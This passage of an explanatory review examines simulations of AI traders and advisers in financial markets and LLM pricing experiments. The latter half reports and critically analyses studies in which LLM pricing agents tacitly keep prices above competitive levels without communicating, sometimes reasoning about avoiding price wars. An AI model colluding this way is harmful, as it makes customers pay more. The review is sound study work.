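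The paper reports no test of any stylized fact. Such a test would have shown little, since an asset whose value jumps by 20% and later falls by 25% within 100 rounds will have extreme returns whoever trades it. More seriously, nobody has checked the price impact $\delta$ against a real market, or the variance floor against a market with different numbers of agents. Ross and colleagues mention the second check as future work.

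### A model of automated wealth management

Kohli's model takes more of its inputs from data. It represents AI advisers that manage portfolios of 20 large US stocks for many clients. Returns without AI trading come from 8,312 days of real data, which the model cuts into blocks of about 20 days and reshuffles. Orders then move prices by a square-root rule, and the effect fades by about 5% a day.

The advisers follow fixed rules instead of using LLMs, and they receive random opinions about the stocks. Kohli sets the correlation between these opinions to match measurements of real models. The main figure is the 0.48 from Ross and colleagues, so the calibration is limited by their 64 situations. The market shares of the AI providers come from usage statistics, in which one provider has 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use.

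| | Ross and colleagues | Kohli |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | LLMs with the researchers' prompts | Fixed rules with random opinions |
| Assets | One | 20 stocks |
| Price response | Constant | Square root of recent orders; stronger when volatility is high |
| Share of AI | 0% to 100% of traders | 1% to 15% of market value |
| What agents share | Comments and starting portfolios | Price data, risk software and part of their opinions |

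From these figures, Kohli calculates that advisers' opinions vary as if there were only about two independent investors, however many advisers there are. Spreading clients evenly over a very large number of providers would raise that number to only 3.5.

Yet similar opinions did not cause market-wide selling in the model. An adviser that rates a stock highly usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions push some stocks up and others down. Replacing the providers' current market shares with ten equal ones changed the size of market-wide falls by 0.2%, with a margin of error of 5%. A one-asset market, such as Ross and colleagues', can't distinguish a fall in one stock from a market-wide fall, because a trader that rates the asset poorly can only leave the market.

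The falls came mostly from automatic risk rules. Half the advisers reduce their holdings when volatility rises above a target, and 30% of them halve their holdings after a client has lost 15%. These rules react to the same prices through the same risk software, so many advisers sell together. When Kohli gave the rules different thresholds, spread the trades over five days and capped advisers' daily trading during a rush, the falls shrank by 63%. The reduction stayed between 59% and 70% under 14 alternative assumptions about factors such as price impact and turnover.

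Provider diversity did limit the damage when false information reached only one provider. When Kohli fed false information to the provider with 80% of the clients, the market fell by up to 1.05%, compared with 0.19% when the affected provider was one of ten equal ones. Diversity made almost no difference when every provider received the same false information.

### The stylized facts barely notice the AI

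Kohli also compared the simulated returns, with and without the advisers, with real ones. The last row of the table shows the five-day market-wide fall that the advisers cause in the worst 1% of cases.

| | Real stocks, 1990–2022 | No AI | AI with 5% of the market | AI with 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual volatility | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 19.7% |
| Excess kurtosis | 9.4 | 8.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
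| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, one day | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Five-day fall caused by AI | | 0% | 1.41% | 2.16% |

All three simulated markets would pass a test for fat tails and volatility clustering, and kurtosis is slightly lower with AI than without it. But in the worst cases, the advisers with 15% of the market push prices down by more than 2%. Validating the model against these stylized facts therefore would not distinguish the market without AI risk from the one with the most. The model also reproduces these facts automatically, because its returns are reshuffled real returns with a small addition.

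The size of the falls depends on assumptions that a comparison with the stylized facts does not test. The falls grow roughly with the square root of the advisers' share of the market, which is close to what Kohli's square-root price rule implies. When Kohli instead made price impact proportional to order size and gave all the advisers risk rules, the fall grew from 3.1% to 10.5% as the advisers' share rose from 5% to 20%.

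Kohli's model replays the real returns of the 2020 crash and adds AI advisers with 10% of the market, which makes the peak-to-trough fall of 39.7% deeper by 8.6 percentage points. In a replay of 2008, the final fall was 1.5 points shallower, because the advisers sold early and had begun to buy again before the market reached its lowest point. Both replays assume that all other investors would have acted exactly as they did. In reality, some would have bought from the advisers at low prices and others would have sold ahead of them, so the Lucas critique also applies here.

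The model is therefore useful for separating causes, such as shared opinions and shared risk rules. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because a conventional program can follow the same rules. Kohli compared the AI advisers with a traditional automated adviser that has identical opinions but reviews each client only once a month, on staggered dates. The AI advisers caused falls 1.5 to 1.9 times as large, so the difference here comes from how often and how simultaneously the advisers act. Only a test with LLMs can show whether they would apply such rules faithfully in a crisis.

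### What central banks are simulating

*Agent-based modeling at central banks* reviews how central banks already use agent-based models for other purposes. They have also begun to apply these models to AI traders. In a letter that members of the UK Parliament published in April 2026, the Bank of England said it was running scenario analysis and simulations of AI risks, focusing on herding that could worsen sell-offs (Insurance Journal, 2026).

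The main project is *Project Logos* (2026), a collaboration between the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks. The project, which started in June, will place LLM agents in a simulated market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of rule-based managers under the same conditions. It aims to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less correlated, what happens under stress, and which interventions help.

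The rule-based managers provide a baseline that most LLM markets lack. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, says the work is meant to show which aspects of agent design could cause herding. It could also test safeguards, such as a market-wide switch that stops trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown.

Besides simulations with LLMs, researchers can use exercises in several rounds, which the Bank has run to study how financial firms behave as they learn of each other's actions. Breeden argues that AI makes such exercises more important. If firms entered their own AI agents in these exercises, with their real instructions and limits, researchers would no longer have to guess how those agents behave.

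### How much autonomy do AI agents have now?

A simulation also needs to know how much AI trading there is. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey carried out with the Financial Conduct Authority and published in October, is one of the few sources. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) gives its figures for AI agents:

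| What the agents may do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Operate with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Operate with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover all of a firm's activities, from customer service to compliance, so the share of firms that let agents trade is smaller than the table might suggest. Fewer than one firm in ten expects agents to execute trades within a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. The summary adds that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions alone. Only about 100 firms completed the full survey, and they described their own practices.

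In November, the Financial Policy Committee similarly judged that the use of AI agents in systemically important functions was limited so far, according to Business Quarter, but called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority. The committee also noted that trouble could arise even if every agent did what its owner intended. In a report that month, the Bank of England said recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them.

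AI tools with little autonomy can still lead to correlated trading. If many fund managers ask the same model for advice and usually accept it, their trades will be correlated even though a person approves each one. Private investors may add to the correlation. Kohli cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% said they used AI tools for investment decisions. Simulations that include only fully autonomous agents would miss both groups.

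The share of each model is just as uncertain. In the Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of financial firms used models from OpenAI, 57% from Google and 35% from Anthropic. These percentages add up to more than 100% because many firms use several providers, and they don't show which model influences which trades. Kohli's figure of 80.5% for the largest provider comes from chatbot use by the general public and may be wrong for investors.

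The firms may also share things other than the model. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members of an expert group that advises the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority said that speed, autonomy and common dependencies could make failures correlated even where the models differ. A survey of model providers would not reveal, for example, that most agents read the same news feed.

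### Hypotheses and forecasts

Forecasting the damage AI traders could do in the next crisis would require all these quantities, and most are unknown. Kohli states that data on trading by AI advisers do not yet exist at scale. Published designs of LLM trading systems can't replace those data. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 systems that researchers had tested in trading, and only 47 of the papers said how orders were executed. Even a researcher with access to a firm's own agent would find its decisions hard to reproduce because, as Ren and colleagues point out, LLM agents do not reliably repeat a decision when given the same inputs.

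These simulations are better treated as a source of hypotheses. BIS says its project aims to be a "reusable foundation for future exploratory analysis" and does not promise predictions. Ross and colleagues say that real markets could amplify or dampen the effects they found. Figures such as Kohli's 8.6 percentage points are also best read as illustrations of what one set of assumptions implies.

Kohli's result that varied risk rules and slower trading reduce sell-offs deserves more confidence than some other hypotheses because it held under every alternative assumption tested. A regulator could reasonably look into it now. But all those tests used the same kind of rule-following adviser, so the result might not carry over to LLMs that decide for themselves when to sell.

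Simulations can also show which measurements are worth making. Kohli's finding that similar opinions do not cause market-wide selling assumes that AI advisers mostly move money between stocks. Researchers could check this without simulating a market, by giving the language models that firms use a realistic portfolio and the same bad news about the economy, then recording whether they switch to other shares or sell everything. If most of them sold everything, the similarity between them would be a much greater danger than Kohli's finding implies.

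## When can a simulation tell us about collusion between AI agents?

AI agents could also do harm by keeping prices high. If two shops let AI systems set their prices, and the systems learn not to undercut each other, customers pay more even though nobody has agreed to fix prices. As with systemic risk, a simulation of this needs the models and instructions that firms would use, and the market they would operate in.

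Pricing simulations have an advantage over simulated stock markets because economic theory gives both the price that competing sellers would charge and the price that a monopolist would charge. Researchers can therefore measure where the agents' prices fall between the two, though it is harder to find out why they fall there.

### The standard pricing experiment

Most of these studies use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* by Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello (2020). Two firms sell similar products. In every period, each sets a price without knowing the other's choice, then sees both prices and its own profit. In the paper, the firms set prices using Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in which a program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation.

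Customers buy one of the two products or nothing. With logit demand, the share of customers who buy from firm $i$ is

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a-p_2)/\mu}+1},$$

where $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a$ is the quality of the products and $\mu$ is how different they seem to customers. When $\mu$ is small, a slightly lower price attracts many customers. The usual values are $a=2$ and $\mu=0.25$, and each unit costs the firm \$1.

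The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which neither firm can earn more in a single period by changing only its own price. Here it is \$1.47, and each firm earns 0.2229 per potential customer. The monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit, is \$1.92, and each firm earns 0.3375. Researchers then place the observed profit $\pi$ between these two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{\pi-\pi^{\text{Nash}}}{\pi^{\text{monopoly}}-\pi^{\text{Nash}}}.$$

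A profit of 0.30 gives $\Delta=0.0771/0.1146=0.67$, about two thirds of the way from competition to monopoly.

Each firm can raise its profit by undercutting the monopoly price. If one firm cuts its price from \$1.92 to \$1.66, its profit rises from 0.34 to 0.41, while the other's falls to 0.20. The classic explanation is that colluding firms resist this because a cut could start a price war. If a cut made both firms return to the competitive price for good, the firm that cut would gain 0.07 once and lose 0.11 in every later period. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) notes that Calvano and colleagues' programs learned something similar, punishing price cuts for a while and then returning to the high price.

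### Two GPT-4 agents and two prompts

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put LLM agents into this market. They first had each of five LLMs set prices for a firm with no rivals, and only GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price. This check is useful because high prices are weak evidence of collusion if the model can't price well on its own.

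Two GPT-4 agents then competed for 300 periods. Each saw its costs, a price ceiling, the results of the last 100 periods and notes it had written for itself. The agents did not know the demand formula and could communicate only through their prices.

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts, running each 21 times. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability", and the second added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

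Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, prices were sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. With the second, prices were much lower, averaging \$1.69, and $\Delta$ was about 0.55. Agents with either prompt knew that a lower price usually sells more, so the hint about lower prices apparently changed what they paid attention to rather than what they knew.

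Prompt wording mattered even more in a simulated auction. Bidders told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, while those told that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt. The average price was \$1.79, and the average profit corresponded to a $\Delta$ of 0.43. If both firms had always charged \$1.79, $\Delta$ would have been 0.89. Prices must have varied a lot between firms, periods or runs, and some were probably above the monopoly price, which reduces profits. Anyone who looked only at the average price would overestimate how well the agents colluded.

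In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran both prompts with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but only 76% of its runs ended above the competitive price, and the average price with the second prompt was below the competitive price. The wording therefore shifted prices in the same direction as it had with the earlier model, but the price levels were different.

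### Do the agents fear a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' notes. Of 88,419 sentences about plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. Such sentences were somewhat more common with the first prompt, which produced the higher prices.

Such notes might not affect the price, so Fish and colleagues tested whether they do. They returned to early periods of finished runs, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its other notes and had it set the price again. Prices rose by 3.9 cents on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 3.8 cents. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, so the inserted sentences did affect the price. But both changes were less than a tenth of the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

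Fish and colleagues also estimated how each agent responds to its rival's last price. A 10-cent price cut by the rival was associated with a cut of about 1 cent in the next period under the first prompt and about 0.2 cents under the second. They describe this as consistent with a strategy of rewards and punishments.

The agents' response to a rival's price cut is consistent with ordinary competition as well as with punishment. A seller who cared only about the next period's profit, and expected the rival to keep its new price, should respond to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. The agents responded less than that, so the regression can't show that they were punishing anyone.

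The response also seems too weak to deter undercutting. A firm that cuts its price from \$1.92 to \$1.66 for one period and then restores it gains 0.074. If the rival responds as the regression for the first prompt predicts, including the slow return of its price to normal, the firm loses only about 0.026 in later periods. The regression averages over mostly routine price changes, so the response to a large cut might be much stronger. Testing this would require forcing one agent to make a large cut and observing how the other responds.

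### High prices without collusion

Lee's experiment shows how prices can stay high for other reasons. It has four competing firms instead of two, which lowers the competitive price to \$1.33 and raises the monopoly price to \$2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four companies, with reasoning set to the minimum, and ran every combination 20 times for 200 periods. The table leaves out three mixtures that include GPT.

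| Firms in the market | $\Delta$ | Average price | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | \$1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | \$2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | \$1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | \$2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | \$2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | \$1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | \$1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | \$1.41 | 5 |

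The firms run by GPT-5 nano had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In most runs, their prices drifted far above the monopoly level and never settled. Customers were worse off than under a cartel, but the firms gained nothing from it. A one-firm test like the one Fish and colleagues used would show whether the model can find a good price.

Firms run by Gemini always opened at \$3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets they stayed there, earning less than half the competitive profit. In their notes, the firms called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a single firm that cut its price to \$1.79 would have earned about 16 times as much in that period. The price stayed high because the firms failed to look for a better one, not because they were colluding.

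Even the markets that settled near the monopoly price show little sign of punishment. After the first 30 periods, when a rival newly undercut a firm, Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next period only 22% of the time, and Claude firms 18%. Talk of price wars doesn't explain the differences between models. The phrase appeared in 53% of DeepSeek's notes and 4% of Claude's, yet DeepSeek's markets were far more competitive.

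The price limits in the prompt may explain part of the result. Lee told the agents that prices must lie between \$0 and \$5, and Claude's firms always opened at \$2.50, the midpoint. Since prices soon stop moving in most Claude and Gemini markets, a higher opening price could lead to a higher final price. Lee could test this by raising the upper limit to \$10, which would change neither the competitive price nor the monopoly price.

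A small pilot in *Sticky Collusion* (2026) gives similar evidence. Two firms run by GPT-6-Luna settled near the monopoly price in three of five markets. When the researchers kept both firms, prices stayed in that range in all 30 periods they then observed. When they replaced one firm with a fresh copy, prices were in that range in only nine of 30 periods. Prices left the range by rising, because new firms opened near the price ceiling stated in the prompt, so the result doesn't show that a new firm broke up a cartel.

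Two programs can reach high prices even without seeing each other's prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) tested seven conventional learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most ended up pricing near cost. The exception was UCB, a simple rule that favours prices with high average profits and prices it has rarely tried. Two UCB sellers stayed close to the highest allowed price, although each learned only from its own profits. They probably tried the same prices at the same time, so they always shared the market and the highest price looked the most profitable.

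A rule like UCB is therefore a good baseline for collusion experiments, much as random traders are for stock markets. The market's design also needs checking. *Sticky Collusion* describes an auction in which each seller has only one lot to sell per hour. Undercutting brings no extra sales, so nothing pulls prices down to the competitive level, whether or not the agents intend to collude.

### Sellers with different goals or information

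Real competitors won't all use the same agent. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that collusion between LLMs breaks down easily when sellers differ. Their model shows why it might. If $G$ is the one-time gain from undercutting, $L$ is the loss per period in a price war, and $\rho$ is the probability that the rival notices the cut, a firm keeps to the high price only if

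$$\delta\ge\frac{G}{G+\rho L},$$

where $\delta$ is the weight it puts on profit one period later. In the two-firm example above, $G$ is 0.074 and $L$ is 0.115. If the rival always notices, $\delta$ must be at least 0.39, and if it notices one cut in ten, 0.87. A seller with $\delta=0$, who cares only about today, always undercuts.

In the main experiments, a DeepSeek model ran both firms. Keppo and colleagues prompted some agents to be patient ($\delta=0.95$) and others to be short-sighted ($\delta=0$). In one condition, they hid the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. They repeated the tests with GPT-5-mini. The values of $\Delta$ below follow from the average prices, assuming both sellers charge the average.

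| Sellers | DeepSeek price | DeepSeek $\Delta$ | GPT-5-mini price | GPT-5-mini $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | \$1.80 | 0.91 | \$2.31 | 0.14 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | \$1.62 | 0.49 | \$2.00 | 0.96 |
| Both patient, one without rival's prices | \$1.58 | 0.36 | \$2.09 | 0.83 |
| Both short-sighted | \$1.47 | 0 | \$1.05 | −1.7 |

With DeepSeek, differences between sellers reduced both prices and profits, as the theory predicts. With GPT-5-mini, they reduced prices but raised profits, because two patient sellers had priced so far above the monopoly level that a lower price was more profitable. Keppo and colleagues say that GPT-5-mini confirms the pattern because its prices fell too. But measured by profit, the mismatched pairs colluded almost perfectly and the matched pair hardly at all, so the claim that differences weaken collusion holds only for DeepSeek.

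A seller that maximizes today's profit should charge about \$1.47, but the GPT-5-mini sellers told to ignore the future charged barely more than their costs and earned about a tenth of the competitive profit. The instruction apparently made the model bad at pricing, so its effect on prices can't be attributed to impatience alone. A milder instruction had almost no effect in Fish and colleagues' experiment. When they told GPT-4 that earlier profit is better than later profit, the average price stayed at \$1.69.

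Keppo and colleagues also tried more sellers and report that prices were 36% above the competitive level with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. These percentages use the competitive price for two sellers, which is too high for larger markets. Using the correct competitive prices (\$1.37, \$1.33 and \$1.31), the markups are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged \$2.00, which is exactly the monopoly price for three. Adding a fourth and fifth seller lowered prices, but they stayed well above the competitive level.

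In Lee's mixed markets, which models were present seemed to matter more than how many different ones there were. Adding Gemini, with its high opening price, tended to raise profits, while the market with one firm of each type was close to competitive. Firms that priced slightly below Gemini earned more than Gemini. None of the seven comparisons between mixed and uniform markets was significant in Lee's main test after correction for multiple testing, so these patterns need replication.

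What the agents see may matter as much as which model they use. When Bichler and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash agents in Calvano and colleagues' market, agents that saw all recent prices, including the rival's, charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price, and so did replacing the price history with a summary. In a version that also updated prices only every 50 periods and chose them partly at random, prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each version had five runs and results varied widely between them. Still, a simulation could easily reach the wrong conclusion about collusion if its agents have more or less information than a firm's real software would.

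### Petrol stations and price cycles

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

The change in margins when competing fuel stations adopt pricing software would be a better validation target than the average price level, because it shows how a market responds to a change. A researcher could estimate from data how stations set prices without the software, simulate two stations that set prices that way, and then give an AI agent to one and then to both. If the simulation matches the real market, margins should rise only when both stations have an agent.

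Existing simulations give mixed results on whether one AI agent is enough to raise prices. When Keppo and colleagues paired an LLM with a Q-learning program, prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for two LLMs. They see this as a possible explanation for the German result, but a station without pricing software doesn't set prices by Q-learning. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, an LLM competed with a simple rule that raises its price after a sale and lowers it after a period without one. The LLM matched the rule's price each time, and both reached the highest allowed price by period 21. One AI agent was enough to raise prices in that run, so whether a simulation matches the German pattern depends heavily on how it represents the firm without AI.

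Even a good match would be better evidence about the simulated market than about LLMs, because the stations used earlier kinds of software. Running Q-learning programs in the same market would provide a baseline.

Researchers can also check simulated price cycles against real ones. Petrol prices in many cities jump and then fall in small steps until the next jump. Bichler and colleagues saw something similar in a run with two differently designed LLM agents. One repeatedly returned to a high price, the other sold just below it, and now and then the first agent cut its price to win back customers. With costs of \$0.10 and a maximum price of \$0.36, the market price averaged about \$0.26. A researcher could compare the size of the jumps, the time between them and which firm moves first.

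However, price cycles alone don't prove collusion, because firms that compete hard can also produce them. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting the other, until the price is so low that one of them prefers to return to a high price. The agents in the LLM run also kept taking customers from each other.

The most direct evidence of collusion would be punishment after a price cut. Researchers could test for it by forcing one firm to cut its price for one period, much as they insert orders to test price impact. If the firms are colluding, the rival should cut its own price by more than is profitable in the short run and later return to the high price. If the rival hardly reacts, the high price lasts only because no firm tries to undercut it, and a firm with a better agent could take most of the market. Data on how real firms respond to a competitor's sudden discount could show whether the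 size and timing of the simulated response are realistic.

### Speculators who hold back

Collusion could also occur in financial markets. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2024) simulates speculators who have private information about an asset's value. If they all trade aggressively, the price soon reflects what they know and little profit is left. They earn more if they all trade cautiously, just as two shops earn more if both keep their prices high.

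These speculators use Q-learning, not LLMs, and they learn to trade less aggressively without communicating. Dou and colleagues describe two ways this happens. When there is little random trading, the speculators can detect an aggressive rival from the price and retaliate by trading aggressively themselves. When there is a lot of random trading, they trade less aggressively because they share a learning error. After an aggressive trade loses money by bad luck, they avoid such trades for too long. Only the first is collusion sustained by a threat of retaliation, but both make prices less informative.

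The first mechanism requires traders to notice and react to how others trade. LLMs mostly ignored other traders in Hansen and Lee's herding experiment, though the pricing agents do follow their rivals to some degree. The second mechanism may not carry over to LLMs, because they don't learn by filling in a table of past profits. Putting LLM agents into Dou and colleagues' market, with the Q-learning speculators as a baseline, would show whether either mechanism still operates. The question is whether traders use less of their information than they would under competition, and matching fat tails or volatility clustering would not help answer it.

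### How often, and at what cost?

A single well-run example is enough to show that something can happen. The experiments meet this standard for high prices. Several LLMs have charged more than the competitive price without communicating or being told to collude, and Fish and colleagues' results held up when demand was slightly random and when one firm had a better product. The evidence is weaker that the agents colluded in the strict sense, keeping prices high because they feared retaliation. It comes mainly from GPT-4, and the effect Fish and colleagues measured was small.

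We cannot yet use simulations to estimate how often AI agents would collude in real markets, because that would require a representative sample of the models, prompts and data feeds that firms use, and no such sample exists. Prices settled near the monopoly level or higher in 17 of Lee's 20 all-Claude runs, but that 85% is the rate for one model with one prompt in one invented market. Keppo and colleagues note that LLM pricing is also too recent for large-scale public data on it to exist.

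Firms will also change their prompts if others earn more. When Fish and colleagues gave two competing firms different prompts, the firm whose prompt hinted at lower prices earned more than its rival. A firm with a high-priced competitor may therefore switch to a more aggressive prompt, which would tend to lower prices. But if both firms use the aggressive prompt, both still earn more than under competition, so switching prompts might not solve the problem.

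The effects of warnings against collusion are just as hard to predict. Garra found that a warning in the prompt lowered DeepSeek's prices but did not fully remove the overpricing. An instruction to avoid collusion made two patient GPT-5-mini agents set prices barely above cost, which no firm would accept for long.

The size of the harm is even less certain, because it depends largely on how researchers model demand. With the usual $\mu$ of 0.25, the monopoly price for two sellers is 31% above the competitive price. If the products were more alike, with $\mu=0.10$, the competitive price would fall to \$1.20 and the monopoly price would be 55% above it, so the same degree of collusion would cost customers much more. Researchers keep 0.25 mainly to compare their results with those of Calvano and colleagues, not because it describes petrol, hotel rooms or groceries. To estimate the cost of collusion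 in one of those markets, they would first have to measure how its customers respond to prices and how quickly new sellers could enter.
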